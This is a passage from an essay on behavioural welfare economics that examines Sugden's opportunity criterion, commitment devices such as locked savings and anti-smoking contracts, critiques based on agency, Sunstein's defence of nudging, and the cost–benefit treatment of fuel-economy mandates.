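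Between 23 and 36 per cent of participants, depending on how strictly Toussaert classified them, ranked having no access to the story above having the choice, and having the choice above getting the story for certain. Almost all of these people predicted that they would resist, and only one of those who then faced the choice read the story, compared with more than 20 per cent of the other participants. Being unsure whether they would give in could produce the same ranking, but it probably doesn't explain theirs. Only 2.5 per cent had the ranking that the standard model of present bias predicts for people who want commitment. They wanted the story removed because they expected to read it if they could.

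Participants who could read the story also did somewhat worse at the task, which suggests that resisting took effort. A laboratory story is a mild temptation, but Toussaert points out that if cigarettes work the same way, a ban on smoking in public places could help people who have already quit. An economist who counted only failed attempts to quit would miss that benefit. A tax might do nothing for former smokers, because they aren't buying cigarettes.

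Extra options can also make choosing harder when none of them is tempting. Psychologists call this choice overload, and it is less general than its fame suggests. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Alexander Chernev and two colleagues found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they like. Shops therefore have reason to arrange their shelves well, but the evidence doesn't support a general presumption in favour of small menus.

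### Trading wine with your later self

McQuillin and Sugden built a model of a storage economy, in which people can keep goods for later, to find out whether a competitive market serves people well when their preferences change. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden works through an example with two periods and two goods, wine and money, where money stands for everything else people consume.

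Charlie is one of many identical consumers. He starts with one unit of wine and one of money, and he can store either at no cost. In period 1 he wants to devote three-quarters of his spending in each period to money and one-quarter to wine. When period 2 arrives, he wants the reverse. He doesn't foresee this change, or perhaps he thinks he ought not to want so much wine.

First suppose that consumers can trade only with one another within each period. They all have the same goods and the same preferences, so the price must settle where nobody wants to buy or sell. In period 1 wine costs a third of a unit of money. In period 2 everyone wants more of it, and the price rises to 3. If traders who predict the rise enter the market, they buy wine in period 1 and sell it in period 2, competing until the price is the same in both periods and they make no profit.

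| | Without traders | With traders |
|---|---|---|
| Price of wine in period 1 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Price of wine in period 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Charlie consumes in period 1 | ½ money, ½ wine | ¾ money, ¼ wine |
| Charlie consumes in period 2 | ½ money, ½ wine | ¼ money, ¾ wine |

With traders in the market, Charlie sells half a unit of wine for half a unit of money in period 1 and buys the wine back at the same price in period 2. The traders have in effect arranged an exchange between Charlie in period 1 and Charlie in period 2. So when Sugden says that people in a competitive market can get whatever they are willing to pay for, the supplier may be the buyer at another time.

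The proof works like the one for a single period. Any plan that Charlie wanted in both periods but couldn't carry out must have cost more than he could afford, so somebody else would have had to trade on worse terms than the market offered.

Sugden gives a more familiar example of the same service. On Friday he plans to spend a sunny Saturday weeding his garden. On Saturday he goes to the seaside instead, where a café owner has bought extra crab for sandwiches because she expected impulsive visitors like him. She prepared for what he would actually want rather than what he had planned. The cinnamon bun counter at the airport provides much the same service. If we are glad of the crab sandwiches, we can't object to the buns merely because the traveller had planned to eat yoghurt.

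But the challenge remains, because in the wine example the traders help the later Charlie do something that the earlier Charlie would have wanted to prevent. Sugden uses a standard utility function in which Charlie's satisfaction in a period depends on the logarithms of the amounts of the two goods, weighted by the shares he wants to spend on them. By his period 1 preferences, which cover both periods, the traders lower his utility from −0.69 to −0.84. By his period 2 preferences, which cover only that period, they raise it from −0.69 to −0.56. Without the traders, the high price of wine in period 2 works like a commitment device, because it keeps him to the amount he had planned to drink.

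Sugden regards the two Charlies as one continuing, responsible person with authority over each decision when he makes it. Someone who sees herself that way should welcome the traders, but if she rejects that view, she learns only that the market will be very good at supplying what she hoped not to buy.

The model also leaves out the trade that would help Ruth most. The day after the treat, she would gladly have paid 3 to avoid losing 10. Suppose a lender gives her 3 on the day of the treat and she repays 3 the next day. On the first day she values this at 3 − ½ × 3 = 1.5, more than the 1 she gets from the treat. But if the loan has no conditions, she can take the money and eat the treat too, so the lender would have to check what she ate and withhold the money if she gave in. Charlie can't make a contract like that, because in period 1 he can choose only what to consume and what to leave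 for period 2, not what his later self may do with it.

### Savers and smokers who bind themselves

Some people accept such contracts outside the laboratory. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a savings account at the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. Customers chose a date or a target amount and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it, except after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one and differed only in this restriction, a written savings goal and a few optional extras.

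The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen customers, and 202 of them, or 28.4 per cent, opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among customers offered the account than in the control group, a gain equal to 81 per cent of what customers had saved before. This average includes people who refused, so if their savings didn't change, each person who opened an account saved roughly 1,450 pesos more. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the near future than the distant future were especially likely to accept, as the theory of present bias predicts. Among men the effect was similar but statistically insignificant.

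A locked account can also keep money from a spouse or from relatives who ask for help, as Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) point out, so some of these customers may not have been protecting it from themselves. A woman who locks her savings away from her brother-in-law gains control over her own money, so the opportunity criterion can easily explain why she wants the account.

Giné and colleagues tested a contract that is much harder to explain this way. The same bank offered smokers an account that paid no interest. Those who signed up deposited money for six months, and most got a weekly visit from a collector. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back; otherwise it went to charity. Eleven per cent signed up, and the average client deposited 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

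Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave surprise tests to smokers who had been offered a contract and to a control group. Those offered a contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass, an increase of more than a third over the control group's rate. Nobody had money at stake by then, so the effect had outlasted the penalty. However, 66 per cent of the people who signed a contract had failed to quit, which means that only about 4 per cent of those offered one signed up and succeeded within the contract's six months. The higher estimate is therefore hard to explain unless some people quit later or the offer itself prompted others to try.

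The people who lost their deposits may have been like Ruth, whose fine was too small. Or they may have known they would probably fail and thought the attempt worth the money. Giné and colleagues also found that the people who failed had deposited less, and several said they had at least cut down. *When Commitment Fails* tested a later Philippine savings account in which clients set their own penalty for defaulting on regular instalments. The account greatly increased average bank savings among people offered it, but people who set their own penalty can set it too low. J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, reviewed twelve evaluations of commitment savings and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

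### Committing to go to the gym more, and less

Economists often treat accepting such a contract as proof that people know they lack self-control. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this inference with 1,248 members of an American gym. Each person could choose $80 with no conditions, or $80 only if she went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. A consistent person has no reason to choose the second offer, because she could take the unconditional $80 and go to the gym just as often.

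Sixty-four per cent of people chose the condition for eight visits, 49 per cent for 12 and 32 per cent for 16. People randomly assigned the 12-visit contract went 3.51 more times on average. But Carrera and colleagues had also offered $80 on the condition that a person went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these contracts, including about half of those who had committed to going more. Hardly anyone can need help both to go more and to go less. Those who accepted both kinds of contract may have misjudged what the offers were worth, or been inclined to say yes to anything new.

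Another result in the study supports this interpretation. When the researchers told members how often they had gone in the past, and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their future visits, fewer members accepted the contracts to go more often. If people signed up because they understood their weakness, understanding it better should have made the contracts more popular.

Carrera and colleagues therefore measured the desire for self-control in another way. Suppose a member expects to make eight visits. An extra $1 a visit should be worth about $8 to her if she wants only the money. If she would pay more than $8, she must also value the incentive to go. On average, members valued each additional visit by their future selves at $1.78. So members did want to change their own behaviour, even though accepting a contract was a poor sign of that desire.

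In the study's model, people give future benefits a weight of 0.55 but on average expect to give them a weight of 0.84. A visit brings long-run benefits of $9.66. Suppose the effort of going on a particular day is equivalent to losing $7. A member predicts that she will go, because she expects to value the benefits at 0.84 × 9.66 = $8.11. On the day, she values them at 0.55 × 9.66 = $5.31 and stays at home.

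By this model, people who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $7.91 each on average with the eight-visit version, $18.69 with 12 visits and $10.51 with 16. The calculation takes the person's long-run view as correct, which Sugden would dispute. That makes the losses stronger evidence against commitment contracts, because the long-run view is the standard that is supposed to justify them. A bonus for each visit would have produced the same extra exercise more efficiently.

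The result needn't hold for every contract. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers whose choice of commitment matched signs of time inconsistency, but only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly. Toussaert's participants predicted their own behaviour very accurately. The gym study shows that we can't measure how many people want fewer options by counting those who sign a form once, though some people may still want fewer options.

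### How often people admit to losing control

Sugden has long doubted that many people see themselves as Ruth does the day before the treat. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), he accepts Thaler's story about a dinner party. The guests were eating so many cashew nuts that they risked spoiling their appetites, so Thaler took the bowl away, and they thanked him. They had evidently wanted not to eat the nuts even while eating them.

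Sugden contrasts the guests with Bill, who eats a fatty diet for years and doesn't believe it is harming his heart. Bill may be wrong, but he isn't failing to control himself, because he sees nothing to resist. Someone else may know what dieticians recommend and decide she would rather have the cake. An observer who sees only what these people eat can't tell them apart from the guests. Sugden concludes that acknowledged failures of self-control are a much smaller category than unhealthy choices.

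How small is partly an empirical question, which Sugden later helped to investigate. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni, Sugden and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which Delaney and Lades asked 142 people to go through the previous day and report their desires. On average, each person reported about ten desires that conflicted with a personal goal, tried to resist five or six of them, and failed with two of those. Putting off a task and using social media were among the most common failures.

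Two failures a day suggest that such problems are not rare, although most were minor. But people did not try to resist 44 per cent of the desires that conflicted with their goals. The traveller who buys a bun may not have tried to resist either. She remembers her plan but may not think it worth keeping.

Grubiak and colleagues ran an online survey about how people judge conflicts between health and enjoyment. Participants favoured spontaneity about as often and as strongly as self-control. Most agreed both that sticking to long-term plans was important and that occasionally taking a small pleasure instead did no harm. The sample wasn't representative, and the survey didn't cover whether people wanted anyone to restrict their choices. Still, the results make it difficult to assume that people generally side with their plans.

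Sugden admitted in 2021 that he had perhaps been too casual about such problems. He gave the example of residents who wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket but can't resist its range and prices. If such people are less exceptional than he told Schubert, his advice that more opportunity is in each person's interest needs to exclude those who, on reflection, want less opportunity.

### A lock as one more option

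Part of the conflict disappears if we count the commitment device as an option. When the Green Bank introduced its locked account, customers could still keep their ordinary accounts, so everyone's opportunity set grew on the day the bank made the offer. Sugden can therefore welcome voluntary restrictions while opposing compulsory ones. In his theory, entrepreneurs also have a reason to supply voluntary restrictions, because they can profit from meeting that demand as they can from meeting any other.

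The lock still shrinks her later opportunity set, and it works only if the bank refuses to open it when she changes her mind. She might then offer the bank a small fee to release her money, and the bank might accept. Both sides would want that trade, but if they were free to make it, the lock would be useless. Even if the bank refuses, somebody else may help her. Ashraf and colleagues note that a customer with a target amount could borrow the missing sum for five minutes, show that she had reached the target and withdraw everything.

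So an economist who wants to protect opportunity has to decide whether to protect the customer's freedom to bind herself or her freedom to change her mind. Sugden's continuing person has authority over each decision when she makes it, which seems to favour letting her withdraw her locked savings. But his traders also rely on binding promises. If Charlie sells his wine in period 1, he can't take it back for free in period 2 just because he has become thirsty. Charlie's buyer has paid for the wine, however, whereas the bank would lose little by returning the savings. That is a reason to let the customer withdraw early, perhaps after a delay, though someone who wanted to protect herself from a passing mood might want a long one.

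Offering locks also does little for people who don't expect to need them. The gym members underestimated how much they would neglect the future, and the first version of Ruth, who expected to refuse the treat, would have turned down a lock even if it were free. Someone could give them better information, as the gym study did. Anyone who imposed the lock, however, would have to overrule what they want now in favor of what they would want if they knew themselves better, which brings back the problems of preference purification.

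Some people cannot lock away what tempts them. A saver can lock up her money with one bank, but a former smoker keeps coming across cigarettes in shops. A ban would spare her the effort of resisting, but it would also stop smokers who don't want to quit from buying cigarettes. By Wicksell's test, those who gain from the ban should offer these smokers something in return. A seller that can recognise its customers can instead refuse only those who ask to be refused. Many casinos, for example, let gamblers add their own names to a list of people the staff must turn away.

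## Whether options are enough without the capacity to choose among them

Unlike a gambler who asks a casino to turn her away, some people don't want to lose any particular option but still feel that they weren't in control of a choice, perhaps because the menu confused them or changed what they wanted. Some economists who share Sugden's doubts about corrected preferences think that his standard neglects agency, the sense of being in control of what one chooses, because it considers only people's options. They include Malte Dold of Pomona College, who has defended the opportunity criterion in law, and Mario Rizzo of New York University, who co-wrote *Escaping Paternalism*, a book against policies that claim to correct people's mistakes.

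### Menus that change what people want

Sugden favors larger opportunity sets because they let a person satisfy whatever preferences she turns out to have. Dold and Rizzo (2021) reply in *The limits of opportunity-only* that the set itself can affect those preferences. For example, people are more likely to choose the first items on a list. Adding a poor option can also make a similar but better one look more attractive, which psychologists call the decoy effect.

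Suppose a cinema sells a small tub of popcorn for £4 and a large one for £7, and Ruth would buy the small one. The cinema then adds a medium tub, also for £7. Hardly anyone would buy it, but it makes the large tub look like good value, and Ruth buys the large one instead. By the Individual Opportunity Criterion, the longer menu is at least as good for her, because she can still have the small tub. For Dold and Rizzo, it also matters whether she feels the decision was hers.

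In his 2018 book, Sugden asks why he should think he lacks autonomy just because ordinary human psychology governs his choices: "What else could govern them?" He regards autonomy as simply a person's sense of being in control of her actions, so Ruth can have it even if her preferences depend on the menu. This seems right as long as she feels in control. But she may feel less in control when she learns why the cinema sells a medium tub, and then she has lost some autonomy even on Sugden's definition.

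Dold and Rizzo describe four opportunity sets, each contained in the next. If larger menus weaken someone's sense of agency, and she cares enough about this, she could rank the smallest set above the largest. That ranking would contradict Sugden's criterion, although the example doesn't show how often people rank sets this way. Their argument doesn't depend on the number of options alone, and they agree with Sugden that choice overload may not be severe in many real markets, because retailers develop conventions that make choosing easier.

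They also describe a hypermarket that opens near a small German town. Residents gain a wide range of goods at low prices, but shopping there may change what they want. Suppose Greta has always bought her bread from the local baker and enjoyed talking to him. After a year of driving to the hypermarket, she cares more about price and variety, and the baker seems slow to her. If the baker is still open and charges the same prices, she has all her old options and many new ones. Her old preferences count against the change and her new ones in its favour, and an economist who rejects preference purification has no way to choose between them.

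Economists can consider agency as well as opportunity. Greta may have compared the shops and decided that she liked the hypermarket better, or she may have drifted into a new habit and later felt that she hadn't chosen the change in her tastes. Her opportunity set is the same in both cases, but she exercised more agency in the first.

Dold and Rizzo measure agency by how much control people feel they have. They acknowledge that this measure does not account for what philosophers call happy slaves, people whose upbringing or oppression has taught them to want what others want for them. The young woman whose family taught her to stay away from the new village school may feel that staying away is entirely her own choice. Dold and Rizzo accept this limitation because they, like Sugden, treat welfare as subjective.

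### Competence, autonomy and control over the process

Other critics take a more detailed account of agency from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to this theory, people need competence (feeling that they are good at what they do), autonomy (feeling that their actions are their own) and relatedness (feeling that they have ties to other people). In *Taking psychology seriously*, Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) use the theory to argue that Sugden's criterion is a step in the right direction but insufficient. They think people also need agentic capabilities, the abilities that let them form preferences and choose among their options.

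Sugden describes an experiment, published by Deci in 1971, that the theory partly grew out of. College students could solve puzzles or read magazines in three sessions on separate days. Deci paid some of them for solving the puzzles in the second session and paid nobody in the third. In that third session, the students he had paid spent less time on the puzzles than the others did. All the students had the same options that day, but the earlier payment had apparently changed what some of them wanted to do. This supports the claim that opportunities can shape preferences, though it doesn't show that the paid students felt less in control or regretted taking the money.

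Sen describes what is missing in another way. He distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which concerns what a person is able to achieve, from the process aspect, which concerns how a choice comes about and whether she makes it herself. For example, someone may want to speak for herself at a meeting even though she knows a colleague would put her case better. Letting the colleague speak might get her a better result, but she would have less control over the process.

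Dold and Paul Lewis, a political economist at King's College London, apply this distinction to Sugden in *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*. They want economists to consider process freedom as well as opportunity freedom. They think process freedom requires the ability to reflect on one's preferences, imagine how one might use one's opportunities, and judge whether the results would fit one's wider goals. As they acknowledge, Sen puts more emphasis on making one's own choices without coercion. Greta could make such choices all her life without examining why she wants what she does.

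### Helping people to choose

These proposals would require different kinds of evidence. To apply Dold and Rizzo's idea, an economist would ask people how much control they feel they have. To apply self-determination theory, she would also look at their skills and their ties to others. To assess process freedom, she would need to know who made each decision and whether anyone had interfered.

Dold and Lewis (2024), in *Towards a Liberal Behavioural Political Economy*, describe two kinds of policy that could help. An assistive cue makes information easier to interpret. For example, telling an admissions officer that the average score on an unfamiliar test is 500 helps her understand an applicant's score of 620 but leaves the decision to her. A boost teaches a skill, such as saving a favourite podcast for the gym to make exercise more appealing. Dold, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Process,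 rationality and human wellbeing*, report that Adam Oliver also supports boosts, along with investment in education and skills.

Hargreaves Heap would go further and have schools, media and a lively arts scene help people think about what to want. He also favours a basic income, because people need time and security to do this. He calls his approach constitutional because a government would judge its rules by whether they help people form their own preferences, without setting a target for how much anyone should weigh or save. Dold and Lewis add public forums where citizens can discuss policy and practise reasoning together.

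The evidence for these larger reforms is less direct. Dold and Lewis cite a 2014 study by Di Domenico and Fournier, who found that people living in more unequal areas tend to feel less competent and autonomous. But unequal areas may differ in other ways, such as crime or the quality of their schools, so we can't infer that a basic income would make people feel more competent or autonomous.

Sugden's standard already supports some of these policies. He defines an opportunity as something a person has the power to bring about if she chooses. Someone who can't swim doesn't have the option of swimming across a lake, so swimming lessons enlarge her opportunity set. But a customer who can't work out percentages is already free to pick the cheapest energy tariff, though she may not know which one it is. Arithmetic lessons would help her choose without adding a tariff to her list, so they would not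 count as an improvement under the opportunity criterion.

### Pursuing agency as people pursue health

Sugden replies that a sense of agency is like health. Both contribute to most people's well-being, and experts can give good advice about both, but an economist can recommend markets without giving that advice. A person who values agency can pursue it through her options. She might turn down a well-paid job for one with more interesting challenges.

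He also limits what his theory covers. Someone's sense of agency may depend on whether she keeps a resolution to run every morning, but keeping it involves nobody else. A contractarian theory concerns the terms on which people deal with one another, so it makes no recommendation about her run.

The comparison with health works well for someone choosing between jobs, who can decide for herself how much pay an interesting challenge is worth. But people also need some health to use their options, since a person who is too ill to work can't take either job. They need some agency for the same reason. To sign up for a course in managing money, someone has to notice that she manages it badly and compare the available courses. The people who would gain most from the course may therefore be among the least likely to take it.

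Sugden allows that agency might matter to a contractarian in two ways that his account of opportunity doesn't capture. One involves failures of self-control that people acknowledge, as when residents wish they could stay away from the hypermarket but can't. Like some of the savers who locked up their money, they might want to restrict their future options. Buchanan thought people could also change themselves in this way. In his example, a smoker who forbids himself to smoke and keeps to the rule eventually loses the desire.

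The other exception is when something affects people's agency without going through their choices. Suppose Greta never goes to the hypermarket, but her friends do. They stop talking about the baker's bread and start serving different food, and gradually she comes to want what they want. Her options haven't changed, so this differs from Ann's loss when the price of apples rose. Greta also can't protect her sense of agency by choosing differently in the shops, because she already avoids the hypermarket.

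This exception would be very wide if people lost agency whenever they picked up a taste from someone else. That happens all the time, so Greta could object to almost any new product that her friends enjoyed. If agency means a feeling of control, the exception is narrower, because most people who learn to like a dish at a friend's table don't feel that they have lost control of their lives. Even if Greta does feel this, it isn't clear what her friends owe her, since they have only changed where they shop.

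The residents might deal with the problem by voting, since Sugden suggests that people may think about agency more readily in politics than in shopping. But if they voted to keep the hypermarket out, those who wanted its low prices would lose an option so that others could feel more in control.

### Whether agency needs an outside judge

In his later article on self-determination theory, Sugden accepts that people need competence and what he calls self-governance, the freedom to decide what to do without direction from others. A shopper can feel out of control if a salesperson pesters her, or if she can't understand the product descriptions. She may also struggle with a huge range that has no familiar brands or search filters. Sugden thinks market regulators can properly deal with such problems.

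Sugden rejects the theory's further ideal of a unified self. Ryan and Deci describe a man who is committed to saving for retirement but sees an advertisement and buys a useless product. They don't count the purchase as autonomous because, on reflection, he would agree that it was inconsistent with his values. Sugden replies that the man saw the advertisement and made a conscious choice, and argues that Ryan and Deci appeal to the man's reflective self much as behavioural welfare economists appeal to an inner rational agent.

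Sugden also doubts that people need to fit all their purposes together. A colleague who helps Sugden set up new software is responding to Sugden's difficulty and needn't see the help as an expression of his own true self. Social life involves taking on different purposes with different people, so it would be odd to treat someone as less authentic because her purposes vary.

How much a regulator must judge people's choices under an agency standard depends on what the standard includes. A regulator can protect self-governance by examining how sellers behave, without evaluating their customers' decisions. Competence is also fairly easy to judge when someone's goal is clear, such as finding the cheapest tariff, but harder when the goal is in doubt. For example, someone who teaches people to save their podcasts for the gym presumably thinks those people should exercise more, though anyone who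 disagrees can ignore the lesson. Dold discusses such difficulties in *Individual Agency in Behavioral Public Policy: New Knowledge Problems*.

Reflection is the hardest part to judge. Van Emmerick and Dold criticise economists who rely on informed preferences, and ask how anyone can know when preferences are "sufficiently reflective". Anyone who wants policy to promote reflection faces the same question. Dold and Lewis's list of agentic capabilities includes the ability to discuss successfully with others whether one has done enough to acquire, say, a refined taste for classical music, so the test depends partly on other people's standards.

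The critics can avoid an outside judge by asking people how much control they feel they have. But then the young woman who stays away from school may count as having plenty of agency. If the critics use a more objective test, somebody has to decide whether her family's teaching has undermined her judgement. It is hard to see how they could avoid both problems.

Even so, judging people's capabilities is less intrusive than judging their true preferences. A teacher who shows Greta how to compare prices doesn't decide where she shops. Rizzo has warned that experts may impose their own values when true preferences are hard to identify. For agency, that danger is greatest when a government removes options to make people feel more in control. The government would have to weigh Greta's sense of agency against her neighbour's cheaper groceries. Training leaves everyone's options in place, except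 that somebody has to pay for it.

Dold and Lewis concede that their ideal may be too psychologically demanding for people. This concession matters because Sugden wants a standard that citizens will accept for themselves, and he suspects that few of them think much about creating their own preferences. In *Behavioural normative economics*, Dold (2023) also argues against focusing only on agency, because citizens care about many other things.

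Sugden writes that, as a man in his seventies, he finds it hugely important to keep his competence and self-governance, while reflecting on why he has his preferences is a luxury. But the importance of competence also supports the critics. His financial adviser could recommend a larger pension to a 30-year-old without knowing what she would want at 80. By then she may have trouble understanding a bank statement, in which case a large pension won't be enough for her to get what she wants from her money.

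## The opportunity-based case against nudging

Teaching people to make better choices takes time, and some will never be comfortable reading a pension statement. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose a quicker way to help, which is to present people's options differently without changing them. A planner might send reminders, put a warning on a label, or change what happens when someone does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein call these changes nudges. Their general policy, libertarian paternalism, is to steer people towards choices that the planner thinks are better for them while leaving the other options open.

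### The cafeteria argument

Suppose the director of a cafeteria knows that customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. They will eat more fruit if she puts fruit there than if she puts cake there. She has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. She could arrange the food at random, or to make as much money as possible, but Thaler and Sunstein think it more sensible to arrange it so that her customers end up better off. If she puts the fruit at the front, anyone who wants cake can still take it.

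The same reasoning applies to defaults, the rules that determine what happens if a person does nothing. As Sunstein points out in The New York Review of Books, phones, mortgages and car rental contracts all have them. An employer with a pension scheme has to decide whether to enrol new staff who haven't filled in a form.

The director might impose her own idea of a good lunch. To prevent this, Thaler and Sunstein say nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Sugden notes how much they rely on this clause. Thaler later complained that critics kept missing it, and suggested that perhaps he and Sunstein should have used bold and a large font as well as italics.

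In an abstract quoted in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein argues that it is pointless to object to nudging in general, since even the weather nudges people. He is right that influence is unavoidable, but a government, unlike the weather, can influence people in order to correct their judgement. Sugden uses a definition on which a government's intervention is paternalistic if it aims to make up for a person's poor judgement about her own good. If a cafeteria director keeps the cake at the back because the fridge is there, she influences what customers eat just as much as if she did it to improve their diets. Customers may not mind the first reason but resent the second, because it means the director has decided that they eat badly.

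So the director can't justify correcting her customers merely by pointing out that she has to influence them somehow. This doesn't make the fruit display wrong, since health seems a good reason to choose between two displays that cost the same. But health is the director's reason, and she needs the "as judged by themselves" clause to claim that it is also her customers' reason.

### Sugden and Sunstein on "as judged by themselves"

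Sugden argued in 2016 that Thaler and Sunstein use the clause in two senses. Sometimes they mean what people would judge if they made no errors, which assumes an inner rational agent. At other times they mean a judgement people actually hold but fail to act on, as when Thaler's dinner guests thanked him for taking away the nuts.

The first sense makes it easy to attribute errors to people. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein observe that more than 60 per cent of Americans are overweight or obese, and that obesity increases the risk of heart disease and diabetes. They conclude that many Americans can't be choosing the best diet for themselves. They infer this mistake from people's diets, without finding a particular mistake in anyone's reasoning.

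Sugden imagines asking Jane, who is seriously overweight and knows what dieticians advise, why she usually takes the cake. She might admit that she can't resist it. Or she might say that her grandparents were thin and died young anyway, that the experts will soon change their minds, or that she will eat better when she is older. A psychologist could find a familiar bias behind each of these three reasons, but Jane doesn't think she is making an error. The director therefore can't say that a nudge corrects what Jane herself would call an error.

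Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that the clause is clear in a great many cases. In one example, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so his doctor sends him text reminders. In another, Edna, a professor, has long meant to join her university's pension plan and is glad when it starts enrolling staff automatically. In a third, Ted wants to stop smoking, and quits after the government requires graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Luke and Edna already knew what they wanted, and Ted recognised that he had a self-control problem. In his 2018 reply, Sugden accepts that the clause makes sense for people like these, but questions how common cases like Ted's are.

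Mary is a harder case. She likes and keeps whichever health plan is her default, whether it is a cheap one with limited cover or an expensive one with generous cover. Thomas has a serious illness and will follow his doctor's advice about an operation, whether the doctor emphasises what he could lose by refusing it or by having it.

Sunstein admits that the clause doesn't give a single answer for Mary or Thomas. He would investigate their welfare directly, or find out what informed people typically select when they choose actively. But he thinks the clause still rules out some nudges, because a nudge fails if people dislike the result. Sugden replies that Thomas's later judgement can depend on context as much as his earlier one did. Just before the operation, he might read a website that emphasises the risks and wish he had refused. So the doctor can't use Thomas's approval at one moment to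 determine which way of presenting the facts was right.

Sunstein's test excludes nudges whose results people dislike under any description, but it is easy to pass. An insurer that earned more from the expensive plan could make that plan the default, and Mary would approve.

The two also disagree about what the clause is for. Sunstein calls people's own judgements the "lodestar", but also says that the lodestar is welfare and that people's judgements are a good way to test for it. If welfare is the standard, a doctor or an economist might sometimes be a better judge than the chooser. In *Behavioral welfare economics*, Sunstein argues that preference-based accounts of welfare pay too little attention to biases and to what makes almost anyone's life good. That view of welfare is defensible, but someone who holds it can't promise to always defer to the chooser.

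Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which is paternalistic about the route but leaves the destination to the driver. Sugden answers that a road atlas, a car mechanic and a chef would then be paternalistic too, and the word would lose its meaning. The comparison works better when someone knows what she wants but lacks information. Thoma describes a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who doesn't know that mince pies contain no meat, so a label would help her get what she already wants. The comparison works less well for Jane, who wants both pleasure and health and hasn't settled on a destination that the cafeteria director could help her reach.

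### Whether public approval is a licence

If the director can't tell what each customer really judges best, she might ask for permission instead. Sunstein cites surveys in which strong majorities supported nudges towards healthy living in several countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia. Research Live's *BE bites* reports that most Americans in one of his polls had no opinion about nudging in general but paid close attention to what each nudge was for. The proposals included graphic cigarette warnings and a rule that grocery stores put healthy food in prominent places.

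Sugden accepts that nudges are popular, but someone may support a nudge because she thinks it will be good for other people, and accept its effect on herself as a minor drawback. The evidence on this is mixed. Jung and Mellers found that approval didn't depend on whether a description mentioned a nudge's effects on "people" or on "you", while Cornwell and Krantz found that such wording did affect support. *Better off as judged by themselves*, an article on whether people want nudges to change their own behaviour, cites a review of government efforts to change health-related habits, which found that support was highest among people who didn't have the habit. Non-smokers who approve of a nudge against smoking, for example, are approving of the government influencing other people's behaviour.

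Sunstein also asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small. Fifty-five per cent somewhat agreed, 15 per cent strongly agreed, 22 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Sugden objects that the question counts even trivial issues, such as a weakness for biscuits. The question also opened with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge.

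Sugden would rather count how many people use devices that restrict them. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" let gamblers lock themselves out for a fixed period. Users locked about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if no one used the button twice, that would be about 156,000 people a year, or 6 per cent of users. But many of the firm's customers may have had no gambling problem to control, and the American gym members showed that people can misjudge how much help they need. Neither figure measures how many people want to be nudged.

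Surveys of approval are still useful to a government, because voters can authorise a nudge just as they can authorise a tax. But a majority can vote for either one when a minority doesn't want it. To satisfy the clause, a planner needs the agreement of the people whose choices she wants to correct. A better survey would ask smokers about help with their own smoking, and word the question in more than one way to see whether their answers were stable.

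### Insurance small print and fuel economy

In Sugden's view, an economist can recommend correcting citizens' errors only if the citizens accept that they make them. Skipping the small print in insurance policies easily passes this test, because most customers know they do it. If a regulator makes insurers print an important exclusion on the first page, customers can still buy the same policies as before. The regulator's choice of clauses will affect what customers pay attention to, but those who skip the small print have a reason to leave that choice to the regulator.

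American fuel-economy mandates are a much harder case. They require each manufacturer to meet an average standard of fuel efficiency across the cars it sells. Their main purpose is to cut emissions, which harm other people, and Sugden counts this reduction as a benefit. The dispute is about the money drivers save on fuel. In *Voluntariness and the bounds of cost–benefit analysis*, Sugden (2023) reports that these savings made up 84 per cent of the total benefits in one government analysis.

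Buyers could already save this money by choosing efficient cars, so an economist who counts it needs to explain why they don't. Sunstein (2023) suggests, as a "behavioral hunch", that buyers concentrate on performance, size and cost, and give too little thought to fuel.

An example with invented numbers, based on Sugden's model, shows how much depends on the hunch. A hundred people rent cars. Seventy choose an inefficient model at $200 a month and 30 choose an efficient one at $240. Each price just covers the manufacturer's costs. The government then requires half of the cars to be efficient. To persuade 20 people to switch, manufacturers cut the efficient car's price to $225 and raise the inefficient one's to $210.

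| | Number of people | Effect per person each month |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the thirsty car | 50 | Pays $10 more |
| Would have chosen the efficient car anyway | 30 | Pays $15 less |
| Switch to the efficient car | 20 | Gains $2.50 on average |

The people who switch refused to pay $40 extra for the efficient car but will pay $15 extra. If their valuations are spread evenly between those figures, the efficient car is worth $27.50 more to them on average, and they now pay $25 more than before. Renters as a whole break even, and the manufacturers lose $250 a month. By Sugden's method, the mandate is worthwhile if the cut in emissions is worth more than $250 a month.

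Suppose that each person who switches saves $30 a month on fuel, or $600 in total. If an economist adds this to the benefits, the mandate passes even if lower emissions are worth nothing. But if these people already considered fuel when they compared the cars, the saving is part of the $27.50, and she has counted it twice. She can add only the part that they overlooked.

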